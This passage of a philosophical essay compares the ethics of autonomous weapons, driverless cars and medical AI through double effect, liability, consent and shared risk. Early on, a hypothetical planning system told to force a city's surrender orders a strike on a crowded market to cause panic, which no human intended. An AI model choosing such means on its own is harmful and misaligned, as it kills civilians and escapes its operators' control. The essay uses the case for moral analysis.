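The engineers want the weapon to dive on radars, but they do not know in which war it will be used or how close to people's homes. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, mention a weapon that engineers program to select targets liberally, on the understanding that the military will use it only where there are no civilians. If the military then sends it somewhere full of civilians, the fault presumably lies with the military. The officer who launches a weapon is therefore more plausibly the one who intends to kill. That officer may not know which radar it will hit, but can still intend to kill, just as a terror bomber intends to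 kill people whose names he doesn't know.

When a machine chooses its own means, the officer's intention is not enough to judge an attack by. Suppose an officer tells a planning system to make a besieged city surrender quickly, and the system orders a strike on a crowded market because its model predicts that the deaths will cause panic. Neither the officer nor the engineers ever thought of the market, so no person had a terror bomber's intention, but the people there are still killed because their deaths help bring about the surrender.

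Quinn thought that people can act through objects. Woollard's *The New Trolley Problem* discusses a case in which a train is on its way to rescue five people when the agent on board sees a man trapped on the track. Stopping to free him would take too long to reach the five in time. For Quinn, an agent who could pull a cord to stop the train and deliberately doesn't has the train run the man over, because the agent controls the train and intends it to go on.

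Woollard doubts that control and intention distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Someone who could stop a log from rolling into an enemy, but lets it roll because he wants the enemy hurt, seems only to allow the harm. A driver who freezes while the car skids towards a pedestrian intends nothing, yet we say that the driver ran the pedestrian over. People treat an ordinary car as an extension of the driver's body. If they came to treat the planning system as an extension of the officer's body, they could say that the officer killed the people in the market, but not that the officer intended to.

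The remaining question is what goal the program was pursuing. The philosopher Linda Eggert describes an autonomous weapon that destroys a weapons factory and also kills civilians. It resembles the tactical bomber if it was targeting the factory and had calculated that the deaths were an unavoidable, proportionate side effect, but not if hackers had turned it on the civilians and the factory happened to be in the way. The ruins may look the same in both cases, so investigators need to know why the weapon acted as it did, which may be impossible if nobody can interpret its software.

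For a system that makes explicit plans, engineers could find part of the answer by deleting the civilians from its model and running it again. The plan to bomb the factory would work as well as before, or better, while the plan to bomb the market would no longer serve its purpose. The test can detect a plan that uses people, though it can't show that the machine has a mind. If Scanlon is right, we don't need the test to decide whether the strike was permissible, because the facts about the target and the expected deaths would settle that.

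### Can a machine make a wrong act permissible?

Eggert also raises a problem she calls "perverting permissibility". It starts from the trolley cases, in which a runaway tram is about to kill five people. Many people think that a bystander may divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but may not push a man off a footbridge to stop it with his body. Pushing him may be wrong partly because the pusher regards him as a tool. A robot cannot regard anyone as a tool, so that part of the wrong would be missing if a robot pushed him. An act that is wrong for a person might then become permissible because a machine does it.

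Francis and Karhu supply a reply, although they were defending a different claim. They argue that a machine's behaviour can be neither justified nor unjustified, and that only the human acts around it, such as programming and deploying it, need a justification. Whoever puts the robot on the footbridge with instructions to push has planned for a man's body to stop the tram, and so has already used him.

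This deals with the footbridge but not the market, where nobody planned the killing. Eggert suggests looking instead to the rights of potential victims, for example by giving a weapon the rule "never kill civilians". That rule would protect the people in the market, but taken literally it would also forbid the tactical bomber's attack, which may be lawful if the side effects are proportionate. A rule against *aiming* at civilians would allow the attack, but whoever wrote the rule would have to explain what it means for a machine to aim.

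Francis and Karhu themselves claim that we may sometimes program a machine to do what a person may not do in the same situation. They give two kinds of reason. One is that other people may know about the program in advance. Suppose the police announce that their robots will answer every kidnapping with overwhelming force, killing the hostages along with the kidnappers. If would-be kidnappers believe this, there may be no kidnappings. Programming the robots this way might therefore be permissible, though it would be wrong for an officer to order such an attack during a real siege. The argument works best if the threat is certain to succeed. Francis and Karhu make the same argument for a machine that would destroy the world in response to a nuclear attack, but only if rival states are sure to behave rationally and there is no chance of an accident.

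The other reason is that programmers may not know whom the machine will harm. Three unconscious patients have blood types A, B and AB. Their disease is about to take one of three equally likely forms, the same one in all three patients. Each form is harmless to the patient whose blood type matches it and deadly to the other two. A medical robot can give a drug to everyone or to no one. The drug would kill the patient who would otherwise live and save the two who would otherwise die.

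A doctor who knew which form the disease had taken would have to kill a particular healthy patient to save two others, and most people would balk at that. But before the disease develops, each patient has a 2/3 chance of dying without the drug and a 1/3 chance with it. Francis and Karhu conclude that programming the robot in advance to give the drug is permissible.

Johann Frick would object that every stage of a procedure must be justifiable to each person at the time, including stages that a machine carries out for us. He imagines a machine that picks ten of a hundred paralysed children by lottery, performs lethal experiments on them, and uses the results to cure the other ninety. Each child might have good reason beforehand to prefer the gamble, but Frick thinks that starting the machine would be wrong. Francis and Karhu answer that it may well be wrong, but that the timing doesn't explain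 why. In their version, a button kills ten children at random, and doctors then learn from the bodies, which none of the children had objected to. Nothing that happens after the button is pressed needs special justification, yet pressing it seems no better than starting Frick's machine. They suggest that it is especially wrong to kill children in order to use their bodies.

This answer leaves the doctrine of double effect largely intact. In the case of the three patients, nobody's death helps to save the others, and a drug that saved all of them would be better. The example supports programming a machine to kill as a side effect when that improves everyone's chances, but it doesn't support programming one to use people as a means. A car maker might meet the condition of improving everyone's chances for all the people who use a city's streets, but an army doesn't meet it for an enemy radar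 crew that it attacks with the Harpy.

### Soldiers and bystanders

An army that sends an autonomous weapon against a trench intends to harm the soldiers in it. If the blast also kills a farmer in the next field, the army may have foreseen his death but did not intend it. Weapons are therefore meant to harm only some of the people they kill.

Even the soldiers differ from the terror bomber's victims. The attacker doesn't need the soldiers to be there and would be content if they went home. Their deaths remove an obstacle, whereas the terror bomber exploits people who were no obstacle to him. The case of a radar crew is more ambiguous still. If the commander only wants the transmitter off the air, the attack would work just as well with the crew away, so strictly speaking their deaths may be a side effect, however close they are to the explosion.

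The farmer's death looks much more like a death on the road. Francis and Karhu make the likeness clearer with a calculation. Suppose a company sells 100,000 cars, each with a one in 10,000 chance of getting into a certain kind of collision. The probability that none of them does is 0.9999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.0045%, so the company can be almost certain that the collision will happen to somebody. The company doesn't want this to happen, just as the tactical bomber doesn't want to kill the neighbours. Both have a duty to reduce the harm. The bomber can give warnings, for instance, and the company can make its cars slow down near schools.

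The intention to kill distinguishes weapons from cars when the victims are enemy soldiers, whom many people think an army may permissibly kill, but not when they are bystanders. Bystander deaths are much harder to justify, so the contrast is weaker where critics of autonomous weapons most need it. A critic who is mainly worried about bystanders can still point to a difference in how the deaths come about, even though nobody intends them. The farmer dies when the weapon works exactly as designed, while road deaths usually involve somebody's mistake.

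The contrast between weapons and cars does hold for civilians in cases of mistaken identity. Suppose the weapon misidentifies the farmer's shovel as a rifle and attacks him. A car that misidentifies a pedestrian as a plastic bag makes a similar error, and nobody wanted an innocent person dead in either case. But the car only fails to avoid the pedestrian, while the weapon is aimed at the farmer, so his death is not a side effect.

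### Cars that choose what to hit

Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, argued that cars might have targets too. Some crashes are unavoidable, and the software will have to choose what to hit. A car that puts its own passengers first should hit the lightest thing available, such as a motorcycle rather than a truck. A car that puts other people first should prefer a sturdy Volvo, whose occupants will probably survive. If it must hit one of two motorcyclists, it should choose the one wearing a helmet. Lin wrote that under either policy, choosing one kind of object over another "very much resembles a targeting algorithm". Stanford CIS's *You or the pedestrian* quotes a 2014 passage in which Lin explicitly made the comparison with military weapons. Programmers also can't claim that they panicked, because they decide in advance with time to think, whereas a startled driver has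 a second or two to react.

Suppose a car's brakes fail as it approaches five people on a crossing, and the software steers it onto the pavement, where it kills a man standing there. The software selected him in the sense that it compared the two paths and took his, but his presence helped nobody. If the pavement had been empty, the car would have swerved just the same and everyone would have lived. In Quinn's terms this is indirect agency, like diverting the tram. The same is true of the motorcyclist with the helmet, since the outcome would have been better if the lane had been empty.

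The two kinds of program also differ in what counts as success. Every person hit makes a crash program's result worse, while a Harpy fails if it hits nothing. Lin is right that both select by category, but called the two only "somewhat related".

The resemblance may also seem closer than it is because we disapprove of some of the choices. Joshua Knobe's experiments found that people are more willing to call a result intentional if they think it is bad. A car that hits riders because they are wearing helmets penalises them for being careful, which is unfair whether or not anyone intends harm. A car that spares a girl and hits her grandmother because of their ages discriminates by age, which the ethics code of the main professional body for electrical engineers forbids.

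Swerving into the man on the pavement can also be wrong, even though he is not being used as a means. Lawlor (2022) argues in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles* that even people who would divert the tram should reject swerving in such dilemmas. Hübner and White (2018) argue in *Crash Algorithms for Autonomous Cars* that the software should distinguish people already involved in a crash from people who are not, rather than simply minimise harm.

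A driverless car could, however, be programmed to harm someone intentionally in order to save others. Woollard discusses an example from Geoff Keeling in which a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd. If the car brakes, the motorcyclist will slide into the crowd and kill the people in it. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, the motorcyclist will die, but the collision will deflect the skid. A program that accelerates therefore uses the motorcyclist to save the crowd. Regulators could forbid such programs and still leave every taxi in service, but forbidding intended harm to people in war would rule out every use of a weapon designed to attack soldiers.

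Common-sense morality also treats doing harm as worse than allowing it, a distinction that seems to matter in these cases and that double effect does not cover. Woollard's *What, if any, harm can a self-driving car do?* adapts a case from Frances Kamm in which a car is rushing a dying passenger to hospital along a narrow road and a pedestrian is trapped in front of it. The pedestrian's death would not help the passenger, so it would be a side effect. Even so, the car should stop, and Woollard thinks the best explanation is that driving on would do harm, while stopping would only allow the passenger to die.

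Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, recounts that Kamm imagined a self-driving ambulance as early as 1996. Somebody has to program it either always to put speed first, even if that means hitting pedestrians, or never to do so. If speed saves more patients than it kills pedestrians, everybody in town might have a better chance of survival with the ambulance that always puts speed first. The same argument was made for the robot with the three patients. Many people would still find it wrong to build such an ambulance, and Francis and Karhu leave open how far improved chances can justify harm. Kamm discussed self-driving cars and medical treatments in a 2020 chapter on the uses and abuses of the trolley problem, and again in *Rights and Their Limits*. According to Nyholm, she sees important differences between real self-driving cars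 and what interested her about the ambulance.

It is hard to say who does the harm when a driverless car hits someone. Lightning violates nobody's rights, and an ordinary driver does whatever the car does, but nobody stands in quite that relation to a driverless car. Woollard thinks there may be no settled answer until people agree on conventions. Driverless cars also change when it is permissible to *allow* harm. A person may usually refuse to step in front of a skidding motorcycle to save someone, because her body is her own. That reason doesn't apply to an empty car, so the law could require the car to intervene where it could not require a person to. If the car has passengers, intervening would put their bodies at risk to save others, which again raises the question of using people. This uncertainty doesn't help defend the Harpy, because its officer launches it in order to cause an explosion.

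### Harm for the patient's own good

Surgeons often intend harm. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a patient's life regrets the injury but means to cause it. Dangerous operations also fit Quinn's definition of direct agency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, because the surgeon deliberately exposes the patient to one risk of death to remove a greater one. Yet people don't generally think this makes surgery wrong.

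The patient's consent is only part of what makes surgery permissible. Francis and Karhu imagine an unconscious man whose cancer has a 2/3 chance of killing him, and an operation that would cure it but has a 1/3 chance of killing him. They think operating is clearly permissible, even though he can't be asked. If a surgeon instead cuts open a healthy visitor and takes five organs to save five other patients, the surgeon still intends to cut and still aims to save life, but the visitor bears the harm and other people get the benefit.

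Anyone who objects to weapons only because the harm is intended would also have to object to surgery, since surgeons cut their patients deliberately. A narrower objection is that it is wrong to harm someone deliberately for other people's sake. This does not apply to surgery, which is done for the patient's benefit, but it does apply to an attack on a trench, unless the soldiers there have lost their right not to be attacked.

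## Does it matter that a target may have lost the right not to be attacked?

If a man attacks a woman with an axe and she can survive only by shooting him, she does not wrong him by shooting. By attacking her, he has lost his right not to be shot, and philosophers call him liable to be killed. *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (McMahan, 2005) separates liability from desert. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody is in danger. Liability gives no such reason, so there is no reason to kill the man once he drops the axe and the danger is over.

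An enemy soldier may have done something that makes it permissible to kill him, whereas a patient or a pedestrian has not, and this difference favours weapons over civilian machines. *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?* (Leveringhaus, 2022) describes two traditions in the ethics of killing, one concerned with the killer's intentions and the other with the moral status of the person killed. Purves and colleagues' demand that killing be done for the right reasons belongs to the first. If the target's status matters instead, a soldier who has lost the right not to be attacked may have no complaint that a machine killed him for no reason. Skerker and colleagues would disagree, because their martial contract does not extend to machines.

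### How soldiers lose the right

On the traditional view, which Michael Walzer defended in 1977, soldiers lose the right not to be attacked by fighting, because they become dangerous to other people. Neither invaders nor defenders therefore do wrong by killing each other, if they spare civilians and follow the other rules of war. Walzer called this the moral equality of soldiers. McMahan points out that someone who accepts it can still condemn a soldier for killing out of hatred. The view is only that the injustice of a war is not in itself a reason to think its soldiers act wrongly.

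McMahan (2004), in *The Ethics of Killing in War*, rejected even that. He borrowed an example from Walzer, in which a bank robber shoots a guard who is reaching for his gun. The robber can't plead self-defence, even though the guard was a danger to him. Walzer thought soldiers were different because governments conscript them, deceive them and appeal to their patriotism. McMahan replied that these facts are only excuses, which reduce or remove the blame for a wrong act but don't make it permissible.

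In McMahan's account, people become liable to attack by being morally responsible for an unjust threat, meaning a threat of harm to someone who is not liable to that harm. Soldiers who resist an unjust invasion threaten only the invaders, who are liable, so these soldiers keep their right not to be attacked, and the invaders are permitted to kill almost nobody.

McMahan argues that people lose the right not to be attacked because they are responsible for a threat, not because they are dangerous. Suppose a villain puts a device in a sleeping woman's brain that forces her to hunt you down. McMahan thinks you may not kill her, though he admits that most people would disagree. He thinks you may kill the villain, even if the villain now lies helpless on a respirator and you need its battery to drive away. By the same reasoning, a few civilians are liable to attack in war. His example is the executives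 of the United Fruit Company, who persuaded the American government to organise a coup in Guatemala in 1954. He still thinks attacks on civilians are almost never justified, since most civilians bear little or no responsibility and an army can seldom tell who bears more.

In *Justification and Liability in War*, McMahan recounts Uwe Steinhoff's objection that soldiers in a just war also threaten innocent people, because their attacks kill civilians. If that makes them liable to attack, the two sides are morally equal after all. McMahan argued in 2005 that nobody becomes liable by doing something justified. He imagined a pilot whose justified attack on a military site will kill civilians just across the border, in a neutral country. In his view, the pilot is not liable, but the civilians don't have to accept being wronged, so they may shoot him down, and he may fire on them first. Replacing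 the pilot with a machine would remove part of this conflict, because the civilians could then defend themselves without killing anybody.

### The careful motorist

McMahan's main example of someone who is liable without being at fault is a driver who maintains his car well and drives carefully. A freak malfunction sends the car towards a pedestrian, who can save herself only by blowing it up. McMahan thinks she may, because the driver chose to set a heavy, dangerous object moving, knowing there was a tiny risk of losing control. McMahan admits that this difference between the two is fairly slight, but one of them has to bear the whole harm, and he thinks it fairer that the driver should.

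A passenger in a driverless taxi chose the journey but neither maintains nor steers the car, so any liability the passenger has is presumably weaker than the motorist's. The managers who put the taxi on the road are probably more responsible than the passenger, but they aren't in the car. McMahan's account may therefore give a taxi company some reason to protect a pedestrian before a passenger when the car can't protect both, but it gives no reason to build a car that looks for liable people to hit.

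### What a machine can tell from a uniform

On the traditional view, much of what determines whether someone may be attacked is visible. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends autonomous weapons partly on this ground. It argues that when regular armies fight each other, identifying a soldier is mostly a matter of matching clothes to an enemy uniform, which machines can already do. The law also protects soldiers who clearly express an intention to surrender, so a machine has to recognise visible signs such as raised hands and a dropped rifle, but it doesn't have to infer unexpressed intentions.

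Where fighters wear no uniform, the weapon could hold its fire until someone uses a gun in the fighting. It would then fail to identify lookouts and people who direct mortar fire by telephone, and a cautious program would treat them as civilians.

Leveringhaus is much more doubtful, arguing that a machine may reliably tell people from objects but can't accurately judge whether a person is a legitimate target, and that it is hard to see how any machine ever could. Part of this disagreement is about where the weapon will be used. A uniform is good evidence that someone is a legitimate target on a front line between two armies, but there may be no uniforms in a civil war. Even on the front line, a uniform doesn't show whether the person wearing it is too badly wounded to fight.

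On McMahan's view, the most important fact about a soldier is whether his side should be fighting, and a weapon's sensors can't detect that. Suppose a company sells the same weapon to an unjust invader and to the country it is invading. Both armies' machines identify uniforms perfectly, spare every civilian and accept every surrender. An inspector who watched them fight would find no difference, yet only the defender's machines would be killing people who had lost their right not to be attacked. Better cameras wouldn't help, because a uniform shows only which side a soldier is on. Each army could enter the missing information itself, but both would enter that their own cause was just.

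McMahan does not want the law to treat the two armies differently. Most soldiers believe their cause is just, and the winners would be tempted to punish the losers merely for fighting. Soldiers who feared that punishment might refuse to surrender. Skerker and colleagues add that no international body can both judge which side is in the right and enforce that judgment. Engineers therefore have little choice but to design for the traditional rules, and the people who build, sell and launch the weapon are left to judge whether the war is just.

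McMahan asks soldiers to refuse to fight unless they can be confident that their war is just, and he thinks widespread refusal could hinder an unjust war. Replacing soldiers with machines removes this obstacle, because machines do not refuse. The obstacle may be small, though, since McMahan also says that governments easily persuade people to fight in even the most unjust wars.

In one respect, machines might follow McMahan's principles better than soldiers do. He holds that liability comes in degrees. In the 1991 Gulf War, members of Iraq's Republican Guard were well-paid volunteers, while many other Iraqi soldiers were conscripts whose government had threatened them and their families. McMahan thinks the coalition may have had a duty to accept greater risks to reduce the harm to the conscripts. An army that knows which unit it faces could adjust its machines' instructions to that unit,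 and it can risk a machine much more readily than a person.

### Why "fewer deaths" measures different things

Because a weapon, unlike a car, is meant to hit something, a lower death toll doesn't always mean that it has worked better.

*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* gives the example of an enemy headquarters in a city, where five to ten civilians work among the soldiers. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms and kill them all, but it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol, so the commander expects it to kill three to five civilians as well. The article concludes that the law would require the commander to use the drone.

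Suppose there are 60 soldiers and eight civilians in the building. The bomb would kill all 68 people, while the drone would kill the soldiers and four of the civilians, which is about 6% fewer deaths. If we count only civilians, as the traditional view suggests, the drone halves the number of wrongful deaths, from eight to four. McMahan could accept that count if the attackers were fighting a just war. If they were not, he would have to count the soldiers too, and the reduction would again be about 6%. Whether a weapon "saves lives", and how many, therefore depends on whose deaths are counted, which may depend on who is using the weapon.

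A count of deaths isn't enough to judge cars either, because a car that is never driven would get a perfect score. Researchers usually divide deaths by distance travelled, and the nearest equivalent for a weapon might be wrongful deaths per military objective achieved. But achieving a military objective may do more harm than good, whereas a journey is normally worth something to somebody. McMahan makes a similar point about proportionality, which people usually understand as weighing the harm of an attack against its contribution to victory. He asks how a Nazi soldier could do this without assigning some value to a Nazi victory. A safer taxi is an improvement whichever company owns it, but on McMahan's view, a weapon that achieves more objectives for every civilian it kills could make things worse overall if it helps the wrong side win.

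Even if an enemy soldier has lost the right not to be attacked, it doesn't follow that his death is a good thing. McMahan writes that when the just war tradition says soldiers are not innocent, it does not mean that their deaths are less tragic. Leveringhaus holds that killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible, and observes that soldiers often die just because they were in the wrong place. A designer who rewarded the drone for each dead soldier would therefore be making a mistake. The aim is to put the headquarters out of action, and it would be better if its staff surrendered. How sure the drone should be before it fires also depends on how bad each kind of error would be.

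### Eggert's double divergence

Eggert generalises from differences like these. She assumes that the same moral principles govern people everywhere, so the rules about defending yourself are basically the same at home, in a car and in battle. She argues that this is not true of machines, and that the principles for machines diverge in two ways.

A car that can't avoid a crash should minimise harm to everyone, whereas a weapon should find and attack only people who have lost the right not to be attacked. Different principles must therefore govern the harm that cars and weapons cause.

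Each machine may also have to follow stricter rules than the person it replaces, but for different reasons. Drivers may, within limits, put their own lives ahead of strangers' lives, and usually don't have to sacrifice themselves even to save five people. A government has to value all its citizens' lives equally, so it may have to forbid cars to favour their passengers, even though the passengers could permissibly favour themselves. Eggert argues that soldiers who kill innocent people may be excused because they were under threat or couldn't find out the truth, but a machine can't be excused for anything. She concludes that the principles for autonomous weapons must be considerably more restrictive than those for soldiers.

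The difference between cars and weapons may be shallower than Eggert suggests. The same principle could apply to both: we should not kill people who have kept their right to life, and should do as little harm as possible when some harm is unavoidable. Under this principle, a car should avoid everybody, because hardly anyone in traffic has lost that right, while a weapon may attack some people in war. People also follow different rules when they drive and when they fight, and Eggert doesn't conclude that they live under two moralities. She seems to be comparing basic principles for people with specific instructions for machines. The difference still matters to engineers, because a machine built for one task can't derive its instructions from general morality, so somebody has to write them.

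### Does the lack of an excuse call for stricter rules?

McMahan's distinction between excuse and permission is a problem for Eggert's argument about weapons. A terrified conscript who shoots a surrendering man acts wrongly, and his fear only reduces the blame. If a machine shoots the man, there may be nobody to excuse, but the rule against shooting him is just as strict. Eggert herself writes that such acts must "remain" impermissible for machines, which suggests that they were never permissible for soldiers.

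Her argument works better if a reasonable mistake can make an act permissible. McMahan discusses this view without endorsing it. It implies that a pilot may bomb a children's hospital if he reasonably believes that it is a munitions store. A machine without beliefs could not get permission in this way, so the rules for machines would be stricter. But the officer who launches the machine does have beliefs, and his mistake may be just as reasonable as the pilot's. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) argues that such machines can't commit war crimes, only malfunction or make mistakes, and that they get their goals from us. If so, some of the soldier's excuses, such as having been given false intelligence, pass to the machine's users.

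A better reason for strict rules is that a machine has no life to lose. A soldier at a checkpoint may be justified in firing at a car that speeds towards him, because waiting could kill him. A robot alone at the checkpoint can wait until the driver's intentions are clear, and the army risks only the robot. This reason concerns what justifies the shot, and it weakens if soldiers are standing behind the robot. It applies equally to an empty driverless car. Eggert's argument from excuses would also apply to cars, since panic can excuse a driver but not software.

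*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues nearly the opposite, that critics already hold autonomous weapons to a standard the law does not set. Bombs can't distinguish between people, yet armies may lawfully use them. The law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. It may require an infantryman clearing a trench to notice that an enemy is too badly wounded to fight, but it does not require this of a helicopter crew. A weapon is therefore not unlawful just because its sensors are poor.

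This is plausible as an account of the law, but it gives armies an awkward incentive to attack from further away, because attackers then know less and are responsible for less. The duty to choose the least harmful feasible means of attack limits the problem, and a special rule for machines might limit it further.

Such a rule could also lead to more deaths. Eggert says that autonomous weapons must attack only liable targets, and the drone at the headquarters would break that rule whenever it mistook a cleaner for a gunman. If the rule forbade the drone but not the bomb, the commander might use the bomb and kill all eight civilians instead of four. On McMahan's account, liability depends on whose war is just, so even a drone that never made such a mistake could not determine whether its attacks complied with the rule.

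## Who has agreed to the risk, and who gains from it?

People can agree to a risk even if they have done nothing to lose their right not to be harmed. If a healthy volunteer in a drug trial accepts the risk of a headache for a fee, the researchers don't wrong her if the drug gives her a headache. Critics of autonomous weapons rely on this idea when they contrast the crew of a radar that the Harpy attacks with a patient who asks for an eye test.

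Agreeing to a risk is different from benefiting from it, and agreement can be actual or hypothetical. Actual consent means saying yes to a proposal one understands and could refuse. Hypothetical consent means only that a person would reasonably have said yes if asked. An ex ante benefit is an improvement in a person's prospects, judged before anyone knows who will be harmed. The volunteer in the drug trial gives actual consent but gets no medical benefit. The unconscious cancer patient in Francis and Karhu's example can't consent to his operation, but he benefits from it and would probably have agreed. We can't infer consent from benefit, because a Jehovah's Witness may refuse a blood transfusion that would save her life.

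### What patients agree to

Before treating a patient, a doctor must normally explain the treatment, its risks and the alternatives, and the patient may refuse. Lawyers call this informed consent. Under *Canterbury v. Spence*, an influential American ruling of 1972, the doctor must disclose whatever a reasonable patient would consider important to the decision. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), published in the Michigan Law Review, argues that this includes the fact that a machine helped make the diagnosis. Courts already treat it as relevant when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or a hospital sends a scan elsewhere for reading.

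The article proposes that doctors should have to tell patients when AI plays a real part in a diagnosis or treatment decision, rather than serving as a background tool. But the rule would not let patients veto the AI or insist on a human alternative. A patient who disliked the software could only refuse a scan that used it or try another hospital. If she went ahead, she would have consented to the scan, but the hospital would only have told her about the AI.

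Texas has two laws of this kind. Since September 2025, doctors there who use AI for diagnosis have had to tell their patients and review the records it creates (Pierce, *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access*). The second law took effect in January 2026 and defines health care to include prevention as well as treatment (Texas Legislature, 2025). It requires providers to tell patients about the AI by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency (TMLT, *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*). A patient who first hears about the AI on the day of an operation has little time to look for a surgeon who doesn't use it. Utah has also legislated on AI in clinical care, and the American Medical Association lists laws on its use in mental health care in Illinois, Nevada and Utah.

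Many patients don't know whether AI is involved in their care. In *Disclosure Without Control* (2026), the doctor Sam Ashoo compares two American surveys. In June 2026, only 16% of 3,488 patients told the Pew Research Center that their doctors or other providers had ever used AI in their care, and 46% didn't know. In the AMA's survey, 81% of doctors reported AI in their practices. Ashoo warns that the AMA's figure covers 17 different uses and includes the 9% of doctors who were not sure which ones their practices had. Hospital leaders were still debating whether to tell patients in September 2026, as Bruce (2026) reported in *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?*

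Several court cases concern AI scribes, programs that record a consultation and write the doctor's notes. A lawsuit accuses Sharp HealthCare, a Californian hospital group, of recording patients without asking them first, according to Medical Daily's *AI Scribes Are Now Recording Millions of Doctor Visits* (2026). A class action alleges that Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio let a scribe's maker take recordings and use them to improve its products, as Van Alstin (2026) reported in *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*. In a third case, a Washington judge likened the recordings to handwritten notes and found that patients had no right to the recordings, according to the AMA's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*.

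These disputes are about privacy rather than wrong diagnoses, but they also depend on how far consent extends. A parent who lets a doctor record a visit so that the notes will be accurate has not, by doing so, agreed to let a company use the recording for its own purposes.

Patients' consent to AI is therefore often weaker than the contrast with weapons suggests. The eye program may be acceptable mainly because the person who bears the risk is also the person it is meant to help.

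### People who never agreed

A taxi passenger chooses the ride and could take a bus instead, but pedestrians and other drivers have no say in whether the taxi is on the road. They accept the dangers of traffic because they have to go out, but they don't give anyone permission to hit them. McMahan draws a similar distinction in an argument about soldiers, quoted in *The Moral Power of Soldiers to Undertake the Duty of Obedience* (Benbaji 2011). A person who walks through a dangerous place at night accepts a risk of being mugged, but does not give anyone permission to mug him. If driverless taxis are acceptable even though pedestrians and other drivers haven't consented to the risk, consent can't be the whole difference between these taxis and weapons.

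In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) defended driverless cars by appealing to benefit. They were replying to Lin, who had imagined the cars halving America's 32,000 annual road deaths. The cars might do this by saving 20,000 people while killing 4,000 who would otherwise have lived, an exchange Lin found troubling. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin agreed that a liberal state may not sacrifice some citizens to benefit others, however many it saves, but denied that allowing the cars would do this.

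They argued that whether a decision is in someone's interest depends on the risks at the time, not on how things turn out. If flying from Egypt to South Africa is safer than going by boat, a friend who recommends the plane gives good advice, even if the plane then crashes. Similarly, a modern glued-in windscreen might delay rescuers long enough for an injured driver to bleed to death. Fitting the windscreen was still in that driver's interest, because it made every journey safer.

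Suppose driverless cars replace human drivers in a city of 10 million people, and everyone's yearly risk of dying in traffic falls from 2 in 100,000 to 1 in 100,000. Deaths then fall from about 200 a year to about 100. If 30 of those 100 people would also have died under the old system, the change saved 170 people and killed 70 others who would have lived. But nobody could have known beforehand which group they would be in, and the change halved everyone's risk, including that of the 70 who died.

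The argument fails if the cars increase the danger to an identifiable group. Suppose the same city has 100,000 wheelchair users, whom the cars recognise poorly, so that about five of them die each year instead of two. The total could still be 100 deaths if everyone else's yearly risk of death fell to slightly less than 1 in 100,000. The city's average would hide the problem, but a wheelchair user would have good reason to object. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin accept that such a group could pose a major ethical problem for the cars.

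*Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller 2015) discusses James Lenman's comparison of two safety policies. Each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so we should expect 40 deaths. One policy halves everybody's risk, which lowers the expected deaths to 20. The other cuts the risk to 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. It lowers the expected deaths to 11, but most of us would still object because it makes some people less safe so that others can be safer. Lenman concludes that anyone who imposes a risk must take precautions for the sake of each person affected, and must be able to justify those precautions to that person.

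The benefit also depends on what we compare the cars with. A pedestrian is safer with driverless taxis than with the human drivers they replace, but might be even safer with no cars at all. Simpson and Müller imagine a world like that of *The Wind in the Willows*, in which only Toads have cars and the Rats, Badgers and Moles always walk. When the first cars arrive, the walkers face a new danger that they haven't agreed to and gain nothing from.

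### Danger that people share

In most cities, many people who walk also drive, so they expose others to the same danger they face on foot. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, used this kind of shared risk to explain when the law should make people pay for accidents. A risk is reciprocal if the people involved expose each other to roughly the same danger. Two pilots flying in the same area do so, but a pilot also endangers the people in the houses below, who don't endanger the pilot in return. Fletcher argued that people must put up with reciprocal risks, but that anyone injured by a nonreciprocal risk has a right to compensation.

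One of his examples is an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher*, in which water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The reservoir's owner had to pay, although it was his contractors who had been negligent. Fletcher suggested that the result would have been different in textile country, where many landowners had dams and reservoirs and so exposed one another to the same danger.

He compared this principle with John Rawls's first principle of justice. Everyone has a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. But a violation of that right doesn't automatically justify a ban. Society may sometimes need to distribute risks unequally and can then compensate the people who suffer.

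According to Fletcher, ordinary drivers endanger one another about equally. By the same test, someone who never drives faces a nonreciprocal risk from all of them. Driverless taxis may reduce the danger to that person while making it less reciprocal, because an empty taxi has no occupant to be hurt and the company's managers aren't on the road with it. This gives the pedestrian a stronger claim to compensation, but little reason to prefer a more dangerous human driver. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suggest that all users of driverless cars should share the cost of accidents through a tax or compulsory insurance.

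Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no convincing moral reason to think that reciprocity matters in itself. Slavny argues that two other considerations override it: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the activity. Both still seem to favour the pedestrian over a taxi company, which chooses where its cars go and earns the fares.

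Simpson and Müller quote Paul Kahn's view that combatants may injure each other only while they stand "in a relationship of mutual risk". An army that sends machines and keeps its soldiers at home would fail this condition, but so would a bomber crew flying above the reach of the enemy's guns. Simpson and Müller think other philosophers have already answered Kahn convincingly. In war, Fletcher's principle would require armies to compensate civilians harmed by lawful attacks, which proportionality does not require.

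### What soldiers give up

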